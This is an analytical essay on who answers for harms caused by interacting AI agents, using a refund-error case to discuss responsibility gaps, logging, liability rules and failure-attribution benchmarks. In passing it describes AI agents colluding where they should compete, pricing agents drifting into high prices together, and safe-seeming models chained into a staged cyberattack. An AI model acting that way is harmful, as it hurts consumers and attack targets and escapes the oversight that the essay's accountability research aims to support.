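The evidence on both conditions is mixed, so an agent could reasonably accept or reject either one. The courier's photo shows a parcel outside a door that may or may not be the customer's. The warning email did not bounce, but nobody replied to it. The system closes the account and the customer loses 300 euros of store credit, although only agent A accepted both conditions.

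The log contains every vote, the evidence behind it and the policy, so the investigator has no facts left to find. But B and C each thought the account should stay open, and A cast a reasonable vote that could not have closed the account by itself. Suppose the policy also requires the disputed item to be worth more than 100 euros, which B and C accept and A doubts. Each condition still passes by two votes to one, and the system still closes the account, but now all three agents think it should stay open. Braham and van Hees's *Voids or Fragmentation* recounts Pettit's argument that none of the individuals can be held responsible in cases like this, where the opposition is unanimous.

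The agents could instead vote directly on whether to close the account. With the two original conditions, it would stay open, even though the group had found that the claim was false and that the warning arrived. The group would have failed to follow its own policy, which the retailer would struggle to explain to an auditor. Whoever designs the panel has to accept either some decisions that most members reject or some decisions that do not follow from the group's findings.

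However, somebody at the retailer chose the agents, the conditions and the voting rule, and a forum could ask that person to justify those choices. The log of votes would not identify the designer, but the minutes of a design meeting might. If the choices were reasonable, nobody is at fault, even though the customer has lost 300 euros.

### Harms that arise between agents

Many of the possible explanations in the refund case involve a single agent's error, such as a misread amount or a failed check. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, concentrate on risks that arise, or become much harder to manage, when several agents interact. They describe three ways in which groups of agents fail:

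- **Miscoordination:** the agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of pursuing it.
- **Conflict:** the agents have different goals and end up with an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for any. The depletion of a shared natural resource is an example.
- **Collusion:** the agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Their experiment on miscoordination used two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on American driving conventions, where drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, where drivers pull over to the left. A third model described each road scene to both copies, which then chose what to do. Two untrained copies failed in 2 of 40 simulations (5%). The specialised copies failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%) because they did not clear a path for the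 emergency vehicle. In cases like these, the log could show that both cars followed the rules they had learned and still blocked the emergency vehicle.

The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately gave the models incompatible rules. On a real road, it would also be easy to blame whoever put an American-trained car in Indian traffic. So the result is better evidence that a group can fail while every agent follows its own rules than that nobody is responsible for the failure. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents could make worse. They also warn that capable agents can together produce disastrous outcomes even when each faithfully serves its principal and their objectives are very similar.

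The refund case could involve miscoordination too. Suppose the checking agent needs fifteen seconds for large refunds, as the vendor's documentation states, but the retailer's system treats no reply within ten seconds as approval. Both systems work as designed, and every large refund goes through unchecked. An investigator would quickly find the mismatch in the logs, but to decide who was responsible for it, they would have to find out whose job it was to make the two systems compatible.

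Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look innocent. Hammond and colleagues cite research on combining models that each seem safe alone to carry out a cyberattack in stages. An investigator might see the attack only by reading the agents' logs together, so better records would help a lot with detection. If a person planned the attack, the records might also lead back to them. But Hammond and colleagues note that such combinations can cause harm inadvertently, and then there may be no planner to find.

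Records can still be useful when nobody is to blame. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, Alqithami (2025) accepts that people often cannot trace a whole system's behaviour to one agent's decision, but still proposes logging the agents' interactions continuously. His system looks for harmful patterns and then adjusts the agents' incentives or rules. He reports that, in simulations with up to 100 agents, these interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the configurations he tested. This is "accountability" in an engineer's sense, since nobody has to answer to a forum. It also works only if someone has the power to adjust all the agents, and nobody has that power across the retailer, the vendor and the bank.

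### Whether the gap exists

Some philosophers think Matthias was wrong about the gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. Holding someone responsible can involve blaming them, asking for their reasons, or demanding that they do better. On this view, the retailer can reasonably demand that the vendor explain the missed refund without proving that an engineer could have predicted it.

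A good log would help the retailer ask better questions, but Tigard's reply would work almost as well with a poor log. The reply's main weakness is that it depends on a broader idea of responsibility than Matthias uses. Matthias wanted to know whom it is fair to hold responsible for what the machine did, and the vendor may be able to answer questions without deserving blame.

Peter Königs is more cautious in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022). He argues that people who believe in responsibility gaps have not made clear when such gaps occur, and he asks why anyone should worry about them if they do. Records can help with the question of when gaps occur. Test results and earlier incident reports, for instance, can establish whether a failure was as unforeseeable as the vendor claims.

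The second challenge is about values, and no log can settle it. Matthias himself accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because of poor visibility and slow radio signals, society bears the loss. A customer who has lost 300 euros might likewise care more about getting the money back than about finding a culprit, and a liability rule could require repayment even if nobody was to blame. But if companies could treat every failure as such an accident, they would have less reason to prevent failures.

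### Void or merely fragmented

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees offer a more precise reply in *Voids or Fragmentation*. Their earlier paper, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), had objected that both Thompson's problem of many hands and what Pettit calls the "problem of no hands" led too quickly to findings of shortfalls in individual responsibility. The later paper sets three conditions for being responsible for a feature of an outcome. The person must be capable of acting autonomously, must have contributed causally, and must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. A responsibility void is a feature of the outcome for which nobody meets all three conditions. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features.

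On this view, the discursive dilemma need not create a void. Agent B favored keeping the account open, so it could have voted that the claim was true, whatever it had concluded. Braham and van Hees consider such strategic voting a reasonable alternative and say that Pettit finds a void only because he rules out such voting. Strategic voting is a poor solution for a panel of AI agents, whatever its merits on a committee of people. The retailer wants each vote to report what the agent found, and strategic votes would make the log misleading. It is also doubtful that today's agents meet the first condition, which includes being able to tell right from wrong.

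Braham and van Hees do think that voids can occur. In one of their examples, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely venues, and they miss each other. Each is responsible for where they went, but neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had an option with a better chance of success. A complete record of both journeys would not change that. One could blame the friends for not agreeing on a place, but that was an earlier decision. Investigators of AI failures will likewise often have to turn from what the agents did to how people set them up.

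Braham and van Hees prove that a decision procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, a party who can force any outcome. Their proof already assumes that the parties know the relevant facts about the decision, so better information would not avoid the problem. However, the proof shows only that every procedure without a dictator will produce a void or fragmentation for some combination of choices and expectations, not how often this happens. It also counts nearly every feature of an outcome as relevant, including trivial ones.

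Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids, which could let culpable managers escape responsibility after disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. Good logs would probably reveal fragmentation in the refund case too. If the intake agent misread the amount and the checking agent never ran, the retailer might be responsible for the wrong figure and the vendor for the missing check. Dividing responsibility this way requires knowing who contributed what, so this reply relies on records more than Tigard's does.

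Even with records, anyone who wants to avoid blame can dispute how to weigh a wrong figure against a missing check. Formal measures of shared causation can inform that judgement but not replace it. Whether a party had a better alternative also depends partly on what it expected others to do. If the vendor had good reason to believe that a human also reviewed every refund above 5,000, the vendor is harder to blame for relying on a single check. The evidence for that belief is more likely to be in contracts and emails than in an agent's log.

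### Holding the group responsible

A group may be responsible even when none of its members is. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is fit to be held responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options and controls which one it takes. A well-organised company could meet these conditions. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares companies with AI systems and tentatively argues that some AI systems might one day qualify as responsible agents too. He would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes uses only if their developers build them to function as moral agents or if an arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

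Braham and van Hees acknowledge that their theorem covers only individuals, so responsibility voids may disappear if groups can bear responsibility. Thompson would object that the idea of collective responsibility distorts the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a related worry, that blaming a group for what a few members did is unjust to the rest. That worry is weaker when a company pays from its own funds than when everyone who works there is morally blamed.

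The group reply works well for the panel that closed the customer's account. The retailer set up the panel, adopted its policy and can restore the 300 euros, so the customer can hold it responsible without knowing how any agent voted. The reply works much less well for the refund. The retailer, the vendor and the bank have separate aims and no common procedure for making decisions, so they are not a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, and better logs would not make them one. A contract that gave them a joint procedure for approving large refunds and a shared fund to pay for mistakes might bring them closer to being one.

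## The case that institutions, not records, produce accountability

Some critics of logging think its supporters should start with institutions instead. A court that lacks a record can order a company to produce one, but logging does not create an institution with that power. Other critics point out that a law or contract can settle in advance who pays for a mistake, so nobody has to search a log for the culprit. Neither group denies that logs can show what agents did, but both doubt that a lack of information is the main reason people fail to answer for harm.

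### Seeing without knowing

Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without knowing* that most calls for transparency assume that insight into a system gives observers the knowledge to govern it and hold it accountable. They list ten limits of this ideal, several of which apply directly to agent logs.

People who have information about a failure may lack the power to act on it. Suppose a retailer learns from its vendor's log that the vendor's checking agent missed one in five large refunds last month. If the contract sets no penalty for missed checks, and moving to another vendor would take a year, the retailer can do very little about it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, cites Ananny and Crawford for the similar point that organisations often continue bad practices unless governments or broad public campaigns put pressure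 on them.

People can also see a system without understanding it. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* (Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea, 2023) adds that even developers do not always fully understand how their systems work.

A company can hide things by disclosing too much. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes organisations releasing so much data that nobody can find the items that matter. This is less of a problem for agent logs than for paper records, because a program can search three million entries for request R-208 in seconds, as long as every company recorded that number.

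Systems also change. If the vendor has updated its checking agent twice since the refund and has not kept the old versions, an investigator may learn little from the current one about why the old one failed.

Disclosure can also shift blame onto the people who receive it, a misuse that *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) warns about. For example, if the vendor gives the retailer a live dashboard, the vendor can later argue that the retailer should have noticed the outage.

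Ananny and Crawford prefer to look "across" a system, at the people, organisations and machines it connects, rather than inside it. In the refund case, that means asking who decided that ten seconds of silence counts as clearance, and whether the vendor knew. These are better questions than how the model lost a decimal point. But an investigator would still need records to answer them, though mostly contracts and emails.

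It is harder to say how often transparency fails in these ways. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency tools, cites Amitai Etzioni's argument that there is little evidence that transparency is an effective means of accountability. A lack of evidence is a reason to doubt that transparency works, but only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Clear disclosure and hard consequences

In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox asks what kinds of transparency lead to what kinds of accountability, and under what conditions. He calls transparency opaque if the information disclosed is unreliable or does not reveal how an institution behaves in practice. Clear transparency provides reliable information about an institution's performance and specifies which officials are responsible for what.

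If the vendor published a figure of 99.9% for completed checks but left out every request that timed out, the figure would be opaque. A log showing that R-208 timed out and naming the manager who set the time limit would be clear. The retailer's own log is in between, because it gives reliable amounts but names only software.

Fox also distinguishes soft accountability, where an organisation must answer for its actions, from hard accountability, which adds the power to impose sanctions and demand compensation. Requiring the vendor to explain the missed check would be soft accountability, and requiring it to repay the 8,100 euros as well would be hard accountability. Fox warns against expecting opaque disclosure to produce answers, or answers alone to produce sanctions. He also observes that transparency works partly through shame, so people who feel no shame may not mind being exposed.

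Work on international development supports this view. GSDRC's *Enforcement and sanctions* concludes that open data cannot make up for missing accountability infrastructure, though well-designed programmes can make disclosure more likely to lead to accountability.

Much of this research is about citizens and governments, so it may be too pessimistic about businesses that have contracts with each other. The retailer can withhold a fee or sue, while a citizen who learns that a ministry's software made a mistake often has no comparable power.

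### Who reads the record

Even a powerful forum needs to understand what it reads. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people who are interested in the system and able to question it. An organisation can share all its code and documentation without being transparent if the relevant audience cannot understand them. The paper mentions the Red River flood in the United States, where officials misread a model's output and wrongly assumed that the dikes were high enough.

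In the refund dispute, the retailer's auditors and the bank's regulator are paid to read such records. For the customer whose account the retailer's three-agent panel closed, hiring an expert would cost more than the 300 euros she has at stake. Bates and colleagues discuss Jonathan Obar's proposal for intermediary organisations, similar to trustees or accountants, that would interpret complex information on people's behalf. A consumer association could do this for hundreds of customers at once and might notice a pattern that none of them could see alone.

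*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) offers a method for finding which audiences lack the information they need. An analyst lists the roles in a system and the questions each role has a legitimate reason to ask, then traces whether the answers can reach that role. In the refund case, the retailer's auditor needs to know whether the check ran, but only the vendor has the answer. Giving the auditor access to the vendor's log might also answer several other questions. However, legislators, courts or the parties to a contract have to decide who is entitled to ask what, because the method does not determine that.

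### Proving that a company followed its rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, makes the more technical argument that disclosing a program's code and data is neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability.

Publishing a program's code is not sufficient for accountability because even experts often cannot tell from the code how the program will behave on every input. Publishing the code also does not prove that the organisation used it for a particular decision. If the program makes random choices, as a visa lottery does, running it again may produce a different result.

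Disclosure is not necessary because an organisation can sometimes prove that it followed a rule while keeping the rule secret. Secrecy can be justified, since a tax authority that published exactly how it selects returns for audit would help people evade tax. Kroll and colleagues wanted such organisations to show *procedural regularity*, meaning that they fixed their rules in advance and applied the same rules to everyone.

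Suppose the vendor's checking agent holds any refund with a fraud score above 70. Fraudsters would like to know that number, so the vendor keeps it secret. It can still make a cryptographic commitment to the rule, which is the digital equivalent of putting it in a sealed envelope. The vendor combines the rule, *f*, with a long random number, *r*, and publishes

C = H(f, r),

where H is a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short string. Nobody can work back from C to the rule. The random number matters because there may be only 101 possible thresholds, from 0 to 100, and without it an outsider could hash each one and look for a match. The vendor also cannot change the rule later, because finding a different rule and random number that give the same C is practically impossible.

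For each refund, the vendor makes a similar commitment to the data, D = H(x, s), where *x* is the data and *s* is another random number. It then announces the result *y*, either "hold" or "clear", and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in C to the data in D gives *y*. The proof reveals neither the rule nor the data.

A standard example of how this is possible uses two balls that differ only in colour and a colour-blind sceptic who doubts that they differ. The sceptic holds them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. Someone who can see colour can always tell him whether he swapped them. A bluffer has an even chance of guessing correctly each time, so the chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The sceptic ends up convinced that the balls differ without learning which ball is which colour. Proofs about computer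 programs use more complicated mathematics, but they also reduce the chance of successful cheating to almost nothing.

With this scheme, the retailer could set its system to refuse any refund above 5,000 that lacks a valid proof of a "clear" result. If the checking agent never ran, there would be no proof and the bank would not receive the order. In a later dispute, a court could make the vendor reveal *f* and *r*, then check them against C. Until then, the vendor would avoid the copy problem described in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), in which someone who shares information usually loses control over what the recipient does with it.

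A proof would be valid even if the vendor had applied its rule to a refund of 9,000 when the customer had asked for 900, or if 70 was a poor threshold. Producing a proof also takes much more computing power than applying the rule, so the method suits fixed rules better than large language models. Someone still has to decide which rules companies must commit to and who may open the envelope. *Structured Transparency* also raises the question of who oversees the overseer, which cryptography cannot settle on its own.

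### Deciding in advance who pays

Liability rules can make much of the search for a culprit unnecessary. Suppose the retailer also runs a marketplace, and the 9,000 euros comes out of an independent seller's account. The seller has lost 8,100 euros, operates no agents and cannot access anyone's log.

If liability depends on fault, the seller has to show that one of the companies was careless. Under strict liability, a party must pay for a certain kind of harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. If marketplaces were strictly liable for wrongful debits, the seller would need only the customer's request for 900 and a bank statement showing 9,000. The seller could still be paid despite Matthias's responsibility gap.

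Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrongdoing. For example, an employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer chose and trained that person carefully. American lawyers call this *respondeat superior*. If a clerk had carelessly typed 9,000 instead of 900, the seller could claim against the retailer without showing that its managers had done anything wrong.

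Several legal scholars have considered treating AI in a similar way. Kolt cites Anat Lior on the analogy with *respondeat superior* and Mihailis Diamantis on "employed algorithms". But the analogy is imperfect. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Kolt also quotes, defines agency as a relationship between persons, and software is not a legal person that can be negligent. A court could perhaps ask instead whether a careful clerk would have done what the agent did. Employers are also not usually liable for the negligence of independent contractors, and the vendor is more like a contractor than an employee. Vicarious liability might therefore cover the intake agent's mistake but not the checking agent's.

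### California's AB 316

California's more modest AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the seller sued under Californian law, the retailer could not defend itself by saying that its intake agent had acted on its own.

The statute removes one defence but does not make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or argue that someone else was at fault. The retailer could say the vendor should have stopped the refund, the vendor could say it never received the request, and the bank could say it had a valid order.

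In a 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Anita Srinivasan argues that AB 316 assumes a single agent and does not allocate harms caused by several companies' agents. She says it does not specify which of the companies loses the defence. That objection seems misplaced, since the wording covers every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI. However, the statute has no rule for dividing the loss among them.

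Her argument is stronger for agents that choose other agents while they work. Suppose the intake agent receives a refund request in Danish kroner and hires a currency agent that nobody at the retailer has heard of. American product liability law has a doctrine for harm involving component parts, but Srinivasan points out that it assumes someone selected those parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether the intake agent's developer had "assembled" a product whose parts it never chose. *Respondeat superior* is also hard to apply, because no human authorised this delegation. A court might find that the retailer authorised it by giving its agent the power to hire others, but that is far from obvious.

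Courts can also hold several wrongdoers liable for the same harm. Srinivasan says this requires evidence of what each agent contributed, which most multi-agent systems do not record. She therefore wants regulators to require a log of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity for each agent. She also suggests three possible rules for allocating liability.

| Allocation rule | Whom the seller could collect from | Evidence still needed |
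|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Any one of the liable companies, for the full 8,100 | Who was liable; each company's share, if the one that paid wants money from the others |
| Proportional fault | Each company for its own share: with a 60–40 split, 4,860 from one and 3,240 from the other | Each company's share, before the seller can recover everything |
| Presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent | The intake agent's developer, unless it rebuts the presumption | Evidence from that developer that responsibility lay elsewhere |

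Joint and several liability is the most attractive of these for the seller, who can leave the companies to argue about how much each owes. It is less attractive for a bank that contributed very little but has the most money.

### The EU directive and missing evidence

The EU's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, changes what happens when evidence is missing. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

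The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. But it compensates only natural persons, and only for certain harms: death or injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The seller's loss of 8,100 euros is purely financial, so the directive does not cover it. If the vendor also supplied an agent that wipes returned tablets, and it wiped the wrong customer's tablet and destroyed her family photographs, she could bring a claim under the directive.

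She would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court could then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the request was proportionate and trade secrets were protected. It could also require the vendor to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which partly answers Kemper and Kolkman's worry about the audience.

The court would presume that the product was defective if the vendor failed to disclose the evidence, or if the customer showed that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use had caused the damage. Once a defect was established, the court would presume that it had caused the damage if the damage was of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the customer would need to show only that a defect or a causal link was likely,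 and the court would presume it. The vendor could rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules shift much of the burden of a missing record from the victim to the manufacturer. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A vendor that never kept a log may have little to hand over, and the customer might have to rely on the presumption about technical complexity instead. A separate law requiring logging, as the EU AI Act does for some systems, could therefore still make sense.

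### Responsibility attached to a role

Srinivasan's third option assigns responsibility according to roles allocated before the accident. The developer of the coordinating agent would be primarily responsible, even if another company's agent made the decisive error.

Companies could extend this idea by contract. The retailer might answer to sellers for every wrongful debit, the vendor might answer to the retailer for every large refund that goes unchecked, and the bank might answer for orders without valid credentials. Reid and colleagues provide some of the groundwork by identifying who could act on each risk in their framework and which risks no existing actor can address. Organisations that share an environment under agreed rules could make these responsibilities a condition of joining, but in open environments there may be nobody to assign them.

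Institutions can also assign a role to a named person. Since 2016, senior managers at British banks have had written statements of their responsibilities. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can act against that manager if they show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps. Because the manager is named in advance, an investigator doesn't have to work out who was in charge, but still has to find out what that person did.

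### Blame without control

Naming a person can also produce a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, blaming an operator who had limited control protects the technological system at that person's expense.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a situation that years of automated flying had left them poorly prepared to handle. They made serious errors, but Elish argued that public accounts focused on those errors and neglected how the automation had shaped them.

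The retailer could easily create a crumple zone of its own. It might appoint a "refunds officer" to answer for every payment above 5,000, send her 400 alerts a day and give her no authority to change the ten-second limit. A log would show that she saw the alert for R-208 and did nothing. To judge her fairly, a forum would also need to know how many other alerts she received that hour and who refused her request for more staff.

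This objection is less serious when the named party is a company. The retailer chose to use agents, can change how they work and can insure itself against their mistakes. But a small vendor on a much larger customer's standard contract may have less control, and the customer could use its bargaining power to make the vendor the crumple zone.

### What liability rules still need from records

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the claimant still has to show who or what caused the harm. That is easy for the seller, who can point to a single debit. It would be much harder for a shopper if dozens of companies' pricing agents had drifted into charging high prices together. Her receipts would show what she paid, but a court would need records of how the agents responded to one another before it could attribute the increase to particular companies.

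After paying the seller, the retailer may want to recover some of the money from the vendor, and the two companies would then need a log to establish whether the checking agent ran and whether its objection got lost. Strict liability therefore only postpones the need for a log, but it still helps, because the seller has been paid and the remaining dispute is between companies that can afford lawyers.

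Deterrence also depends on recourse. Suppose mistaken refunds cost 100,000 euros a year. The vendor could prevent 60,000 of that by spending 10,000 on a more reliable service. The retailer would have to spend 40,000 on extra staff to prevent the same 60,000. If the retailer cannot recover any of its losses from the vendor, it will hire the staff, the vendor will do nothing, and the two companies together will spend 30,000 more than necessary. The retailer could instead pay the vendor to improve its service, but it would want records showing that the vendor had done so.

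### Common ground

Despite their slogans, both camps rely on records and institutions. Defenders of logging expect regulators and courts to act on what the records reveal. In the institutional camp, Srinivasan wants mandatory logging as well as allocation rules, and the EU directive depends on courts being able to demand evidence. Both camps also want companies to make the important decisions before deployment, whether about which fields to log or who will pay.

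They still disagree about priorities. When a victim mainly needs compensation and the harm is easy to link to one transaction, the institutional view is more convincing, because a bank statement and a strict rule can help the seller more than a perfect log. Logs become more valuable when companies have to divide the cost or prevent the next mistake. Liability also gives companies a reason to keep logs. A retailer that has to repay every seller will want evidence to use against its vendor, and it can refuse to buy a checking agent that doesn't provide any.

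## Can the agent that caused a failure be found from the log?

If the retailer wants the vendor to repay some of the 8,100 euros, somebody has to work out from the log which agent caused the failure and at which step. Engineers call this failure attribution. A person can read the five entries of the refund log in a minute, but some logs run to more than a hundred steps, so researchers have been testing whether language models can do failure attribution. The best methods now identify the right agent in about seven cases out of ten and the right step in about half.

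### The decisive error

A failed run often contains several mistakes, some of which make no difference to the result. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looks for the *decisive error*, a mistaken action by one agent that, if replaced with a correct one, would have made the run succeed. In this counterfactual test, everything before the mistake stays the same and the later steps follow from the correction.

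An agent's mistake at a given step is decisive if correcting it would have made the failed run succeed. When several mistakes meet this test, Zhang and colleagues treat the earliest as the cause. A later method, *ASCon* (2026), instead allows a failure to have several faulty agents and steps.

Suppose the customer did ask for 900 euros and the intake agent misread it. If the intake agent had read the figure correctly, the right amount would have gone out, so its mistake passes the test. The checking agent's failure to object also passes, because an objection would have prevented the loss. Under this rule, only the intake agent is to blame, because its mistake came first.

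*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If an agent whose job is to catch errors misses one, the paper attributes the failure to that agent, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under this rule, the vendor's checking agent caused the loss.

So two sensible definitions, applied to the same facts, point to different companies. The difference matters a great deal to the retailer and the vendor, though hardly at all to an engineer who can repair both agents.

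Both definitions also assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so an agent that did nothing has no step of its own. A program reading the refund log would have to choose among five entries, none of which belongs to the checking agent.

### Three ways to read a trace

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a language model find the decisive error:

- All at once: the model receives the task and the whole trace, then names an agent and a step.
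- Step by step: the model sees one more step at a time and decides whether that step contains a mistake. It stops at the first one it finds.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then receives only that half and repeats the process. A trace of 64 steps takes six decisions.

A model that reads a long log all at once can miss a small detail. Reading step by step helps it notice such details, but it has to judge each action before seeing the consequences, and it can stop too early at a harmless mistake. In a binary search, choosing the wrong half once permanently excludes the right answer.

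On the longer traces in the study, reading everything at once used about 17,000 tokens per trace, binary search 35,000, and reading step by step 88,000.

### The first results

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for the task, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 are from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. The tasks are practical questions that require several steps, such as searching the web and reading files. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the decisive errors, a little under half an hour per run.

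With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent, achieved by reading the whole trace at once, and 14.2% for finding the step, achieved by reading step by step. Random guessing would have scored 20.6% for the agent and 11.6% for the step, so the model was much better than guessing at naming the agent but only slightly better at finding the step. Reading all at once found the step less often than guessing would have. All these figures are averages that give the shorter and longer traces equal weight and include tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

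Accuracy fell as traces got longer, and on the longest ones all three methods found almost no decisive steps. Many of the misses were close, however. Counting any answer within five steps of the right one as correct, reading the whole log at once was 43.1% accurate on the Magentic-One traces. Narrowing a hundred steps to eleven would help an engineer. It would be less useful to the retailer, because five steps in either direction covers the whole refund log and all three companies.

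The methods did better at finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. A retailer with a thousand failed refunds might likewise learn that its checking agent most often caused the failure, even if no program could determine what went wrong with request R-208.

### What a fuller log adds

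Incomplete logs might explain some of these errors. The Who&When traces contain what each agent produced but not everything it received. If an agent searches for the wrong year, for example, a reader may not be able to tell whether it misread its instructions or received the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

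A second benchmark, TraceElephant, was built to measure the difference. It contains 220 failures: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a coding system. SWE-Agent is a single agent with separate parts for planning and using tools, so a fifth of the benchmark tests attribution to a component rather than to one of several agents. Each trace includes the full input to every step, along with the agents' roles, instructions and tools, and the system's design and code.

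The best method that worked from the trace alone used an agent that could review all the outputs, then open the full record of any step that seemed suspicious. Using GPT-4o and given the correct answer, it identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. The table shows how the results changed with the information available.

| What the reader had | Right agent | Right step |
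|---|---|---|
| Full trace and the correct answer | 66% | 30% |
| The same, without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| The same, without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| The same, without metadata or inputs | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace, without the correct answer | 59% | 26% |
| Full trace, the correct answer and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%". This is a relative gain. Accuracy in identifying the step rose 13 percentage points, from 17% to 30%, so even with the full trace, the reader picked the wrong step in seven cases out of ten.

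The gain is still good evidence for logging, because the same model read the same failures and only the information changed. It also shows what to log. OpenTelemetry's default settings would record less than the least detailed log in this test, because they would leave out even the model's outputs. A retailer that logs everything its own agents do still has no record of the instructions or inputs given to the vendor's agent, so the results without metadata or inputs are probably the better guide for that agent.

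When the reader was not given the correct answer, its accuracy fell by seven points in identifying the agent and four in identifying the step. Someone investigating a real failure may not know the correct answer, though developers usually know it for a test question. The refund case is easier in this respect because the customer's message would show the right amount.

Re-running the system helped surprisingly little, adding three points for identifying the step and less than one for identifying the agent. The program proposed up to three possible errors, replayed the run up to each one, steered the agent away from the mistake and checked the next three steps. Chen and colleagues did not let the corrected runs finish, because many failures came from the design of the whole system and fixing one step might not have rescued the task. Their replay therefore tests only whether behaviour improves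 over the next three steps, which is a weaker standard than the counterfactual test. Their reason for stopping early also suggests that some failures have no single decisive error.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the reader found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. Most of that system's decisive errors occur early, when it plans the task and divides up the work.

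### How reliable the labels are

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, and the human annotators did not always agree with one another. In TraceElephant's first round of labelling, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. By that standard, the agent labels are usable with caution and the step labels fall slightly short. The paper reports that the traces were divided among three annotators but not how many traces more than one of them labelled, so it is hard to know how much data the two figures are based on.

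The annotators then discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, so each trace has a single official answer, which could still be wrong. When a model picks a different step, it may sometimes be one that an expert had also considered. But the annotators' disagreement was too small to explain why models miss most of the steps.

The Who&When annotators had similar trouble and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They also applied the counterfactual test by judgement, rather than by correcting each step and rerunning the system.

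Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting the errors themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a much larger successor with 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted an error into each and kept only those that failed as a result, so they know which step caused each failure.

However, a planted error can be easier to spot than a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that could reveal the answer. It also examined AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 there, but only because its better results on planted errors offset its worse results on natural ones.

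For *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults in real coding runs, then discovered that a simple rule could find one kind perfectly by looking for a side effect of the planting. They gave those results no weight as evidence. At present, researchers can be certain of the labels only when they plant the faults, and planted failures may not be realistic. Who&When and TraceElephant use natural failures, so their labels are uncertain, but they are probably the better guide to what an investigator would face.

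### Trained attributors and newer models

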